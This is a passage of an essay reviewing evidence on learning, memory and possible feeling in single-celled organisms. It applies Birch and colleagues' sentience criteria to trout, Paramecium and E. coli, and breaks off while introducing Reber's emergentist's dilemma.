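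In 2026 Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues looked for that trace. Many forms of lasting memory in animals depend on making new proteins, so they gave the cells two drugs that block protein production. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that the drugs made the cells habituate faster. Gadye suggests in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* that *Stentor* stores the memory by attaching chemical tags to proteins it already has, and that blocking the production of new ones left more resources for tagging. *E. coli* does something comparable when it records recent conditions as methyl groups on its receptors. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) emphasises that neurons use similar molecules. This is good evidence that some of the chemistry of memory is older than brains, but no one proposes a neuron's chemistry as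 a sign of feeling.

*Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread across a whole dish. It normally avoids bitter substances. In 2016 Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour made *Physarum* cross quinine or caffeine to reach food, and over several days it stopped hesitating. It hesitated again after time without the substance. Slime moulds that had got used to one substance still avoided the other, so they were not just tired. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, one *Physarum* can pass such a habit to another by fusing with it. This suggests that the memory is some material in the cell, although nobody has established what.

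Another experiment comes closer to what people call expectation. The slime mould *Physarum* slows down in cool, dry air. After a few regular spells of such air, it slowed when the next spell was due, although the air had not changed. Mason and Lavery thought that learning how long a gap lasts might require awareness, so either *Physarum* is aware or some kinds of timing do not need awareness. The second explanation seems much more likely, because a chemical cycle that falls into step with the spells would continue for a while after they stopped.

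*Physarum* can also find the shortest route through a maze between two pieces of food, by spreading everywhere and then withdrawing from the dead ends. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Tweedy and colleagues on amoebas and human cancer cells, which get through mazes by a different method that looks like foresight. These cells break down the attractant around them. This soon uses up the supply in a short dead end, so the remaining attractant leads them towards the source.

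Habituation also occurs in mammalian cells grown outside the body. The biochemist Daniel Koshland found it in the signalling of cultured cells from a rat tumour. Someone who thinks habituation is a sign of feeling in *Stentor* would have to think it is a sign of feeling in those cells too.

### Learning that one event predicts another

To demonstrate associative learning, an experiment has to show that pairing two events changed behaviour and that neither event alone would have done so. Beatrice Gelber, an American psychologist, attempted this in 1952 with *Paramecium aurelia*, which eats bacteria. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes how she repeatedly lowered a wire into a drop of liquid containing the cells, coating the wire with bacteria on every third trial. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than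 before. Cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase. In later experiments the effect lasted three hours when she spread out the training but not when she crammed it together, and she eventually found effects after twelve hours.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that bacteria had probably come off the wire and stayed in the water, so the cells were gathering around food. Gelber replied that she had stirred the liquid between trials and that Jensen's own tests used far more bacteria than hers. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they stirred the liquid vigorously before the final test. Brette mentions that the stirring may have erased what the cells had learned, but considers the evidence against Gelber stronger than her defenders do.

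Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring may have taught the cells that bacteria were everywhere and not only near the wire, since animals stop responding to a signal if food is just as common without it. This is possible, but the cells would have had to learn it from one stir after training had ended. Jensen's explanation predicts the same result more simply. A better test would be to wash the trained cells and move them to fresh liquid, put untrained cells into the liquid the trained ones had left, and lower a clean wire into each. The washed cells should cling to the wire if Gelber was right, and the untrained ones should if Jensen was right. Gershman said in The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* that the criticism of Gelber stuck because people already assumed that single cells could not learn.

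The experiment most relevant to harm is by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, who in 1979 trained *Paramecium caudatum* with a vibration followed by an electric shock. The cells came to give an avoidance response to the vibration alone, and still did so up to 24 hours later. Shocks can make an organism react more strongly to everything, which would look like learning. In a review that Tomasik quotes, Fernando and colleagues objected that the experiment had not excluded this. But according to Gershman and colleagues, Hennessey's team also gave some cells vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and these cells did not learn. That comparison is designed to exclude this alternative, so the criticism seems mistaken. The weakness is that earlier attempts to train *Paramecium* with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, partly because the treatment may have changed the chemistry of the water.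 Fernando and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the 1979 experiment, and Gershman and colleagues cite nobody who has.

Gershman's laboratory has since reported associative learning in *S. coeruleus*. In the experiment, described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, a device gave a few dozen cells a weak tap, which made few of them contract, and a strong tap one second later. It repeated the pair every 45 seconds, which gave contracted cells time to extend again. Over about the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and then this response faded. Learning to associate the taps would explain the rise, and habituation to the strong tap could explain the later fall. But the rise might also occur because strong taps make the cells more responsive to any tap for a while. Giving other cells the same taps at unrelated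 times would distinguish these explanations, but Refractor mentions no such group.

Amoebas may also be able to learn this way. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) used an electric field as the signal in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, and Money explains that the amoebas learned where in the field to look for food. Like Gelber's work, this study concerns food, not harm.

| Organism | Finding | Likely kind of learning | Record |
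|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor roeseli* | Milder escape responses come before contraction and detachment | Unclear | Failed in another species in 1967; confirmed in 2019 |
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Ignores repeated jolts | Habituation | Several laboratories since 1969 |
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Contracts at a weak tap that precedes a strong one | Association, or greater responsiveness to any tap | New in 2026 |
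| *Paramecium* | Clings to a wire that carried food | Association, or attraction to leftover bacteria | Repeated, but vigorous stirring removed the effect |
| *Paramecium* | Avoids a vibration that preceded shock | Association | 1979 experiment; older shock studies inconsistent |
| *Physarum* | Ignores quinine or caffeine | Habituation | Reported in 2016; habit also transfers by cell fusion |

I think Hennessey is probably right that a *Paramecium* can learn to avoid a vibration. If so, Mallatt and colleagues are wrong to claim that cells are capable only of non-associative learning. But this would be little evidence that the cell feels the shock. Mallatt and colleagues also argue that associative learning does not require consciousness, and people can learn in this way while asleep.

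Learning an arbitrary new action would be better evidence, but nobody has convincingly shown it in a cell. The nearest attempts tested whether cells could learn to escape from a narrow glass tube. In 1940 French found that *Paramecium* became faster at escaping by swimming downwards, as if it had learned what worked. But when Hinkle and Wood ran a similar test on *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam downwards more often even when the way out was at the top, so they had not learned how to escape.

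### Bacteria that prepare for a change

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it first becomes warm and then runs short of oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie found in 2008 that warming the bacteria switches on some of the genes they need to live without oxygen, even while oxygen is plentiful. They described this as associative learning, partly because the response weakened in bacteria kept in conditions where warmth and low oxygen no longer went together.

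Robinson and colleagues argue instead that mutations happened to link the two responses, and spread because they helped bacteria survive in guts. A cell that has never left a warm, airy flask responds in the same way, so it hasn't learned the link. They find no convincing evidence that any bacterium learns an association during its own life. Their description is better because the population changed over generations. People inherit such links too. Newborns suck on whatever touches their mouths, but we don't think they have worked out that nipples give milk.

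Nesin and Chandrankunnel replied in 2025 that bacteria have many signalling pathways that converge and branch, so genetically identical cells can respond differently to the same conditions. They take this flexibility as a sign of conscious decisions. Robinson and colleagues had already attributed such differences to chance variation in the amounts of protein in each cell. Nesin and Chandrankunnel answer that neurons also vary by chance, which is true but shows only that random variation is compatible with consciousness. They present no new experiment, but they cite evidence that *E. coli* remembers earlier swarming (the collective movement of a colony over a surface) and passes this memory on for up to four generations, apparently through iron in the cell.

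In a 2026 experiment that adds to the evidence for memory, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech gave the same pulse of food to *E. coli* from a stable environment and *E. coli* from one that alternated between plenty and famine. The bacteria from the changing environment adapted to it much faster, according to The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* adds that the memory lasts across generations. So a bacterium's response depends on recent experience as well as inherited genes. But the bacteria did not learn that one event signals another, so the result does not contradict Robinson and colleagues on association.

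It seems that a bacterium could, in principle, learn an association. Fernando and colleagues designed, on paper, a network of genes that would let a single cell do this. If an engineer put this network into *E. coli*, few people would think that the bacterium had begun to feel anything, which is another reason not to treat this kind of learning as strong evidence of feeling.

### Ether, lidocaine and cells without nerves

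General anaesthetics such as ether and local ones such as lidocaine also affect organisms without nerves. Within minutes, ether stops mimosa leaves from folding and Venus flytraps from closing, and the effect wears off once the ether has gone, according to *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (Greenleaf, 2025). Drugs like lidocaine immobilise *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium*. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* (Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues, 2023) reports that anaesthetics disrupt bacteria, yeast, worms and flies in broadly similar ways.

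Arthur Reber, the psychologist who proposed that every cell is conscious, and his colleagues see sensitivity to anaesthetics as evidence of feeling. They ask why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to drugs that block pain. They also point out that many anaesthetics come from plants, and suggest that a wounded plant releases them to relieve its own stress.

Robinson and colleagues answer that the drugs act on parts that plant and animal cells have in common. In people, anaesthetics work mainly on ion channels, including those that respond to the signalling chemicals glutamate and GABA, and also on microtubules, the fine tubes that help give a cell its structure. Plants use their own versions of these for other purposes, so the drugs disturb them as well. Plants that make cocaine, morphine and similar compounds store them away from living tissue and release them when an animal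 crushes the cells, which discourages the animal from eating more. Cell walls and plugs protect the neighbouring cells from these compounds.

The shared target need not be a channel. An anaesthetic's strength closely follows how well it dissolves in fat, which led researchers to suspect that the drugs act on the fatty membrane around every cell. For propofol, a common general anaesthetic, most researchers now agree that the target in people is one type of GABA receptor, although how this causes unconsciousness is unknown.

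Reber could accept all this and say that feeling depends on the same channels, so ether stops the flytrap's feeling along with its movement. That is consistent, but ether would stop the trap whether or not the plant felt anything, so the experiment is not evidence either way. Lidocaine also blocks firing in a nerve that has been removed from the body, and nobody infers that the nerve was in pain.

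Greenleaf proposes a more elaborate test, which would measure how well a plant's electrical and chemical signals are coordinated. On Greenleaf's theory, conscious organisms have highly coordinated signals, so ether should reduce coordination by at least 40 per cent, and coordination should recover within twenty minutes of removing the ether. But a plant's electrical signals depend on ion channels, so if ether blocks those, coordination will fall and recover even in a plant that feels nothing. A result of no change could count against the theory, but the predicted fall and recovery would not distinguish it from this ordinary explanation.

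Kippenberger and colleagues tried to show that propofol impairs memory in *Physarum*. They built a maze with five forks in a row, put an oat flake at the end of the left branch at each of the first four, and left the last fork empty. They soaked the flakes in oil for 50 runs and in propofol mixed with the same oil for another 50.

| Fork | Food on the left? | Turned left, oil only | Turned left, propofol |
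|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | Yes | 79% | 54% |
| 4 | Yes | 71% | 59% |
| 5 | No | 41% | 57% |

Kippenberger and colleagues interpret the first three rows as learning. But at each of those forks there was food on the left, and *Physarum* can follow the chemicals that food gives off. Only the last fork tested memory alone, and there *Physarum* showed no preference even without the drug. They acknowledge that the figures may be lower with propofol simply because the drug repelled *Physarum*. Offered oil on one side and propofol on the other, with no food, it avoided the propofol in 75 per cent of 30 runs. The concentration was also far above what anaesthetists use to sedate people. The experiment does not show that *Physarum* remembered the left side or that propofol made it forget.

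### What this means for painkillers in fish

Robinson and colleagues' reply also limits what we can learn about fish from painkillers. If a drug stops a response, we know only that it acts somewhere between the stimulus and the movement. Anyone who rejects Reber's argument about flytraps should also reject the argument that trout must feel pain because lidocaine stops them rubbing their lips.

Morphine provides somewhat better evidence than ether because it is more selective. Ether stops a flytrap from moving, whereas morphine calmed injured trout without sedating them, and in zebrafish it acted through opioid receptors rather than by disturbing membranes in general. Fish and mammals, unlike flytraps, inherited these receptors and the nervous pathways they work in from a common ancestor. Morphine is therefore more likely to do the same thing in a trout as in a person, although it might act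 only in the spinal cord.

Injured zebrafish moved into water containing lidocaine, which is evidence that they sought the drug and were not merely affected by it. This makes them harder to compare with a plant under ether. An experimenter could offer the same choice to *Stentor* or *Paramecium* after a mild injury. However, lidocaine immobilises some ciliates, so cells that drift into it may stop swimming and collect there without having chosen it.

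## Lists of criteria for pain, applied to fish and to cells

Nearly every result in this debate can be explained without assuming that the animal feels anything. A painkiller may calm an injured trout only by quietening its nerves, and a trout may feel nothing as it learns to avoid a net. Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for one decisive experiment and drawn up lists of signs instead. No single sign proves that an animal feels pain, but each should be more common among animals that do, so each sign found raises the probability. *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023), an article from the London School of Economics, describes this approach as relying on common sense and probability.

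### The early lists

Two lists of criteria for pain were published in 1991, one by the ethologist Patrick Bateson and the other by a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics, edited by Smith and Boyd. The working party's list had seven criteria. Four concerned the nervous system: receptors for noxious stimuli, higher brain centres, pathways between the two, and opioid receptors. The other three concerned behaviour. Painkillers should change the animal's response, the animal should act to limit damage to its body, and it should keep responding, refuse to undergo the procedure again, or learn which events predict harm. A European food safety panel applied this list in 2005, in a report that shaped the European Union's rules on animal experiments.

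In 2014 Lynne Sneddon and three colleagues published a longer list, which included guarding a wound, choosing to take a painkiller and accepting a disadvantage to avoid a stimulus. Sneddon's group later used seventeen such criteria to argue that fish feel pain. In *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain*, Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues call the evidence substantial. The neurobiologist Edgar Walters examined the seventeen criteria and thought they were useful for finding pain-like states in fish, but he wanted more research on what makes those states aversive.

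### The eight criteria

In 2020 the British government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch and four colleagues whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, found the 1991 list too narrow in some places and too loose in others. Opioid receptors are too narrow a requirement, because an invertebrate might regulate its responses with other chemicals. "Functionally similar to the human response" is too loose, because a reflex would qualify. Their own list has eight criteria:

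1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that can integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Chemicals that affect the nervous system alter its response to noxious stimuli in the way one would expect if they eased pain. They may be the animal's own neurotransmitters or drugs such as painkillers.
5. It trades off a threat against a possible reward, flexibly enough to suggest central processing on a common scale of value.
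6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound, in a way that probably involves representing where on the body the harm is.
7. It learns to associate noxious stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid them. Habituation and sensitisation do not count.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller. It may learn to take the drug or to prefer a place that supplies it, or it may put the drug ahead of other needs such as food.

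Birch and colleagues then rate their confidence that the animal meets each criterion. Confidence is very high if the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and high if they are convinced although some doubt remains. It is medium if they have concerns about the reliability of the studies, low if there is little evidence, and very low if the evidence is seriously inadequate. Low confidence does not mean that the animal probably fails the criterion. Only criteria met with high or very high confidence count towards the grade.

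| Criteria met | Grade |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence |
| 2 | Some evidence |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the other signs are absent |

Octopuses met seven of the eight criteria and true crabs met five. In an update of the review, Schnell and colleagues report that cuttlefish and squid each met four and nautiluses met one. Nautiluses scored low because few people have studied them, so a score reflects the state of the evidence, not how much an animal feels. Birch and colleagues say that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, whereas jellyfish and sea anemones, which have nerves but no brain, would not convincingly meet any.

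The eight criteria overlap, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Irvine (2022) notes that the eighth largely repeats the fifth and seventh, since an animal shows that it values a painkiller by learning or by making trade-offs. An animal that meets the behavioural criteria will also usually meet the first three, because an animal that tends a wound must have detected the injury somehow. In *Animal sentience research*, the same team's reply to its critics, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) accept this overlap as a drawback of having a list long enough to be useful for little-studied animals.

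### Starting from signs or from a theory

Crump and colleagues call their approach "theory-light". They wanted signs that people with different theories of consciousness could all accept as relevant. The list still requires one assumption, that pain has a role in flexible, centrally controlled responses to injury. Someone who thinks feelings have no effect on behaviour would have no reason to accept criteria 5 to 8.

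The alternative is to derive the criteria from a theory of consciousness. Key and Brown, whose theory requires one brain network to monitor another, proposed adding such networks to the list. Crump and colleagues declined because nobody had looked for these networks in invertebrates. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms started from a theory of what feelings are for. His criteria, in *Truly minimal criteria for animal sentience* (2022), include being alive, having several survival needs, and being able to meet those needs in new situations and learn from doing so. Crump and colleagues reply that the first two, which a bacterium meets, are too easy to satisfy.

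A theory can explain why a sign matters, which a list cannot do. But if the theory is wrong, so are its conclusions, and there is no agreement on which theory is right. A list is less exposed to that risk, but its conclusions are vaguer. A list also depends on the human case. Crump and colleagues concede that evolution could have produced any one of these abilities without feeling in another species, but they think it less likely that it produced all of them that way. This is reasonable if the abilities are separate, but much less so if one mechanism explains several of them.

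### Scoring a trout, a *Paramecium* and *E. coli*

Birch and colleagues did not score fish, because British welfare law already covered all vertebrates. The table applies their definitions to the evidence on trout and on the two best-studied kinds of single cell, and includes evidence from related species, as they did. Someone else could reasonably rate several entries a level higher or lower.

| Criterion | Trout | *Paramecium* | *E. coli* |
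|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high: recordings from single receptors in several studies | Fails, very high: no nerve cells | Fails, very high: no nerve cells |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high: the tectum and pallium handle several senses | Fails, very high: no brain | Fails, very high: no brain |
| 3. Pathways between them | High: anatomy supports a route to the forebrain, though critics dispute the recordings | Fails, very high | Fails, very high |
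| 4. Effects of drugs | High: morphine reduced rocking and rubbing without sedating the fish | Low: lidocaine immobilises a relative, perhaps by simple paralysis | Very low: anaesthetics disrupt bacteria, but not their response to harm in particular |
| 5. Trade-offs | Medium: goldfish weigh food against shock, and trout weigh company against it | Very low: signals add up in the cell's voltage, which falls well short of the criterion | Low: it balances repellents against attractants, but through one simple pathway |
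| 6. Flexible self-protection | Medium: trout rubbed injured lips in some experiments but not in others | Fails, medium: the position of its channels explains which way it flees | Fails, high: it turns at random and tends no part of itself |
| 7. Associative learning | Very high: several species learn that a light predicts a shock | Medium: a controlled experiment in 1979, with no known repetition | Very low: no convincing case within one cell's life |
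| 8. Valuing a painkiller | Low: one brief report, on zebrafish | Very low: apparently untested | Very low: apparently untested |
| **Met with high or very high confidence** | **5** | **0** | **0** |

The trout meets five criteria, which counts as "strong evidence", the same grade as a true crab, but this grade could easily change. If the dispute over the recordings lowered criterion 3 to medium, the trout would drop to "substantial evidence". It would rise to seven criteria and "very strong evidence" if other laboratories confirmed the rubbing and the zebrafish's choice of lidocaine.

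Learning is the only behavioural criterion among the five, and simple learning is weak evidence because people can do it unconsciously. In their reply to critics, Crump and colleagues suggested tightening criterion 7 to exclude the simplest kind, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm. Fish would still meet it, because goldfish have learned to press a lever for cooler water, but *Paramecium* might not, because its 1979 training used a single signal.

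"Strong evidence" here means only that the evidence is strong enough to justify some precautions. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues explain in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025) that nobody who uses the list claims that meeting five criteria makes sentience certain, or even more likely than not.

### Would almost everything pass?

Diggles and colleagues, who criticised the research on fish pain in 2023, object that such criteria exclude almost nothing. Protozoa avoid harm, and some biologists say that bacteria learn, so a test based on avoidance and learning would count them as feeling pain along with trout.

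The objection succeeds against the 1991 list. *Paramecium* and *E. coli* both act to limit damage to their bodies, so they meet one of the seven criteria outright. *Stentor* changes its response when an irritant persists, so it perhaps meets another. But the list had no threshold, so it is hard to say whether meeting one or two criteria was enough to pass.

Neither cell meets any criterion on the 2021 list with high confidence, and avoiding harm is no longer a criterion. The learning that biologists report in bacteria is mostly either adaptation to a stimulus, which criterion 7 excludes, or a link, evolved over generations, between two events. Birch and colleagues drafted the behavioural criteria with this problem in mind, and wanted them to pick out abilities that need central processing.

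Roundworms are a harder case than bacteria. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and Irvine argues that it meets three criteria. That would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience, a result she considers implausible. The philosopher Kristin Andrews takes the same animal as a reason to think that nematodes may be sentient, and raises the wider question in the title of *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?* (2022). Crump and colleagues reply that the grades are a rule of thumb, and that Irvine has good reason to depart from them because the worm fails other criteria. This is sensible, but it means that counting criteria isn't enough, and somebody has to judge which failures are important.

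Decerebrate mammals are a harder case for the list than any cell. They have nociceptors, and morphine weakens some of their responses. Decerebrate rats lick their wounds, and decerebrate cats learn that a tone predicts a shock, so what remains of the brain must connect hearing with harm. If the second and third criteria are read generously, these mammals meet six, one more than the trout. Crump and colleagues say that they found no evidence of people tending wounds flexibly, trading off risk and reward, or valuing painkillers in sophisticated ways without awareness. This is a good reply about people, but it doesn't cover the rats. Either those rats feel something, as Merker's theory allows, or an animal can meet the standard for "strong evidence of sentience" while feeling nothing. If an animal can do that, the trout's score is poor evidence that it feels pain.

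### Are the nerve criteria a prejudice?

A single cell cannot meet criteria 1 to 3, because by definition it has no nociceptors and no brain. Criterion 4 also mentions the nervous system. Reber, Baluska and Miller, who believe that all species can feel pain, say that bacteria "fit the criteria very nicely" if one deletes the references to nerves and replaces "animal" with "organism".

Without criteria 1 to 3, which concern nerves, the trout still meets two of the remaining five with high confidence: the effects of drugs and associative learning. *Paramecium* and *E. coli* still meet none. The nerve criteria therefore account for much of the gap between fish and cells, but not all of it. If another laboratory replicated the 1979 experiment, *Paramecium* would meet one of the five, compared with the trout's two.

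Crump and colleagues reject Reber's claim because they consider its evidence weak. They note that Reber and Baluska's support for avoidance learning in single cells came from Jennings's observations of *Stentor* in 1906, and their support for decision-making from a magazine article that playfully credited *E. coli* with free will. They add that even good evidence about ciliates would not carry over to bacteria. They are right about bacteria, but they go too far in saying that there is no evidence of the relevant kind for single cells, because the 1979 *Paramecium* experiment had proper controls and Gelber's work should not be dismissed.

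Reber's argument does better if one translates the nerve criteria into functions instead of deleting them. There is a precedent for this. Researchers once required a neocortex, and Birch and colleagues replaced it with any brain region that integrates information. Fischer and colleagues defend the change by comparing it to eyes, which evolved perhaps forty times with different structures that all allow some form of sight. If structure matters so little, one could go a step further:

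- "nociceptor" becomes "a receptor that triggers escape from harmful things";
- "integrative brain region" becomes "a part that combines several kinds of signal";
- "nerve pathway" becomes "any connection between the two".

*E. coli* then meets all three criteria with very high confidence, because its receptors detect repellents and act on the enzyme CheA, which combines their signals. *Paramecium* also meets them, since its membrane channels all affect the same membrane voltage. Both cells therefore qualify as having "substantial evidence of sentience". On a loose reading of criterion 5, *E. coli* meets a fourth criterion, because it balances food against repellents on a common scale.

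One problem with these criteria is that very many things would meet them. A heating controller with a smoke alarm, for example, has a detector for harm and a circuit that combines the detector's signal with the temperature. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins argues in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines* (2022) that simple machines could meet even the original eight criteria. Sneddon and her colleagues answer such comparisons by saying that a machine only mimics responses to harm that people have programmed into it. Crump and colleagues warn that the reasons behind the criteria may not hold outside evolved organisms. Neither answer excludes *E. coli*, because it evolved and nobody programmed it.

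Restating the integration criterion so that it applies to cells removes what made integration worth looking for. A fish can store information about harm and use it later for a different action, which *E. coli* cannot do. Responding to good and bad is also different from feeling them as good or bad. The philosopher Evan Thompson thinks a plausible case can be made for feeling in all living things, but in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) he still finds a gap between responding and feeling.

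Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) propose a fairer standard for plants. They argue that showing a plant is sentient would require finding both behaviour like that of sentient creatures and functional analogues of the mechanisms that cause such behaviour in those creatures. Because this standard does not mention nerves, a cell could meet it, though *E. coli* does not, for a reason biologists can check.

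Every creature that has reported pain has a nervous system, so it is not a prejudice to look for the kind of processing that nervous systems do. Excluding cells by definition is harder to defend. Birch and colleagues give the practical reason that criteria an organism could meet without a central nervous system would not win wide support among scientists. That is a fair consideration when advising a government about crabs, but it is not evidence about bacteria. Citing the zeros in the first three rows as evidence that *E. coli* feels nothing would assume the conclusion. In an earlier exchange with Reber, Birch had argued that his proposals for protecting animals did not extend to microbes because credible indicators were lacking.

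### Whether a list can be proved wrong

Critics also object that claims of sentience based on such a list cannot be falsified, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. Defenders of fish pain count lip-rubbing in trout as a sign of pain, but they can also explain why awake trout do not rub their lips and why cod hover instead. Each explanation may be right, but together they make the claim compatible with any result.

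The results from the 2021 list raise the same suspicion. Crump and colleagues report that in their reviews of cephalopods, decapods and insects they never found evidence leaning towards failure on any criterion. They suggest that journals may be reluctant to publish negative results, or that the animals may really be sentient and the criteria good. The second explanation would be more persuasive if they had also scored animals they expected to fail.

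The insect biologist Meghan Barrett, one of Fischer's co-authors, notes that the worm *C. elegans* fails criterion 2. She adds that biologists have mapped every connection in its nervous system, so this is more than a lack of evidence. She expects sponges, which have no nerves, to fail most of the list. The scores are therefore falsifiable. Trout, for example, could have turned out to have no nociceptors, and nobody had shown that they had any until 2002.

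It is much harder to test whether a high score indicates feeling, because nobody can check an animal's feelings independently. But researchers can test part of this link in people. Some studies reported that hidden cues can teach people when to press a button. Those reports did not hold up, but if they had, learning new actions would have become weaker evidence of feeling in fish. Crump and colleagues accept that such findings should change the criteria. They also support the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal to compare responses with and without awareness within an animal. An experimenter could hide a signal or distract the animal, and see whether it loses an ability that people lose without awareness.

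*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents the dispute as a conversation. The sceptic argues that science should explain something only by causes that researchers have independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing the effect. Darwin, for example, pointed to what animal breeders achieve before he explained adaptation by natural selection. The sceptic says feelings in animals do not meet this standard. The moderate, whose view is closest to Birch's, answers that we know from our own case that feelings exist and influence what we do. For example, he went back to a museum because he had enjoyed it the year before.

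Feelings do seem to explain some of what people do, which is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep feelings out of science altogether. The argument gives much less support to the claim that fish feel pain. Enjoyment can bring a person back to a museum, but a goldfish could avoid a feeding place through some mechanism that involves no feeling. Lists of criteria are meant to make that explanation less likely, and they can do so only to the extent that the abilities on them are hard to produce without feeling.

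### Revisions since 2024

In 2024 Andrews objected that tests of this kind can only count in favour of sentience. Fischer and colleagues agree that the scheme needs to change here, because it gives no credit either to an animal that fails a criterion or to one that nobody has tested. Probability theory supports them, because if passing a test makes feeling more likely, failing it must make feeling less likely. Suppose a species has a 50 per cent chance of feeling pain, and that 80 per cent of species that feel pain and 40 per cent of those that don't would pass a test. Passing raises the chance to 67 per cent and failing lowers it to 25 per cent, while an untested species stays at 50. Failures to find rubbing in awake trout should therefore reduce confidence that trout feel pain, by an amount that depends on how good the experiments were.

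Fischer and colleagues also suggest weighting the criteria. As an example, they would score a preference for painkillers out of two points and associative learning out of one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points. Walters would probably approve, since he regards most of the criteria as having no necessary link to suffering, and considers learned aversion and learned preference the best evidence. If medium confidence earns half the points, low confidence a quarter and very low confidence none, the table gives these totals:

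| | All eight criteria (out of 9) | Without criteria 1 to 3 (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| *Paramecium* | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *E. coli* | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights are arbitrary, as Crump and colleagues objected when other critics proposed weighting in 2022. Fischer and colleagues answer that explicit numbers let people see whether their disagreement affects the result. Here, disagreement about the weights has little effect on the order, because the trout leads on any reasonable weights. But nearly half of the trout's points come from having a vertebrate's nervous system, and someone who doubts that a fish's brain can produce feeling would give those points little weight.

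Fischer and colleagues' third suggestion is to generalise from one species to another only as far as a trait's evolutionary history allows, whereas Birch and colleagues pooled the evidence for whole orders of animals. The genes behind nociception are ancient and have changed little, so finding them in flies is some evidence that fleas have them. Social living in bees has appeared and disappeared many times, so one species is a poor guide to whether another is social. Among fish, nociceptors in trout are good evidence of nociceptors in salmon, but not in stingrays. Lip-rubbing varies even among teleosts, so it should count as evidence only for the species that do it.

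## Theories of consciousness and the case for and against cell experience

*E. coli* meets almost none of the criteria for pain. Someone who believes that cells feel can answer that the criteria come from animals with brains, and that the right theory of consciousness might lead us to expect feeling in a bacterium anyway. According to Thompson, the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel gave the name biopsychism in 1892 to the view that all organisms feel. Haeckel himself thought that all matter feels.

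### The cellular basis of consciousness

The best-known modern version is Arthur Reber's cellular basis of consciousness (CBC). In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) hold that all living organisms, and nothing else, are conscious, aware of themselves and capable of experiences that feel good or bad. If they are right, a bacterium in a toxin feels something unpleasant, and a person's mind is an aggregate of the consciousness of individual cells. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* (2026) also dates consciousness to the first cells, around 3.8 billion years ago.

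Much of the evidence for CBC is behaviour. Reber and his co-authors write that bacteria learn, remember, find their way, make decisions and sometimes take risks for other cells in a colony. In *A bull-session with bacteria*, Reber has an invented tuberculosis bacterium ask how it could absorb good molecules and avoid toxic ones unless the good ones felt good and strong salt hurt. Biologists can answer this question for *E. coli* without referring to feeling. The cell steers using the phosphate on the protein CheY and the methyl groups on its receptors.

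The same imaginary interview describes a more impressive memory. *Caulobacter crescentus*, a bacterium that spends part of its life attached to a surface, adjusts its metabolism when a wave of salty water hits it. For up to two hours afterward, cells that have been through this survive a second wave better than daughter cells that have swum away. This is a memory in the sense that a past event changes a later response. A suntan is a memory in the same sense, since it protects the skin for weeks after exposure to the sun, but it doesn't involve any recall.

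Reber and his co-authors also find it inconceivable that unfeeling genetic mechanisms could produce so many abilities, since each would have had to evolve separately. Calling the cell conscious does not remove this difficulty, because a conscious bacterium would still have had to evolve one set of proteins to adapt to a repellent and another to survive heat.

CBC attributes a cell's consciousness to certain of its parts. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021) proposes the electrically excitable outer membrane and the cytoskeleton, the protein filaments that give a cell its structure. It describes the membrane as the cell's primary "nanobrain" and proposes a second one in cells with a nucleus, around the nucleus and the structures that organise the cell's filaments. The 2023 paper lists three requirements for consciousness: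 a membrane, a cell-wide apparatus that takes in and assesses information, and a memory that the cell can retrieve and use.

*E. coli* arguably meets all three requirements, but so does a robot vacuum cleaner, if its casing counts as a boundary. Reber and his co-authors say that only living cells qualify. The requirements do not explain why, so being alive must contribute something more, which the theory leaves unspecified.

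### The emergentist's dilemma

A more interesting argument for CBC does not depend on what bacteria can do. Suppose that birds were the first conscious animals. Then they evolved from ancestors that experienced nothing, and someone should be able to say what changed in their neurons to bring experience about. Nobody can, and the same problem arises for any other animal one might choose. Reber calls this the emergentist's dilemma. Spelled out, the argument is:

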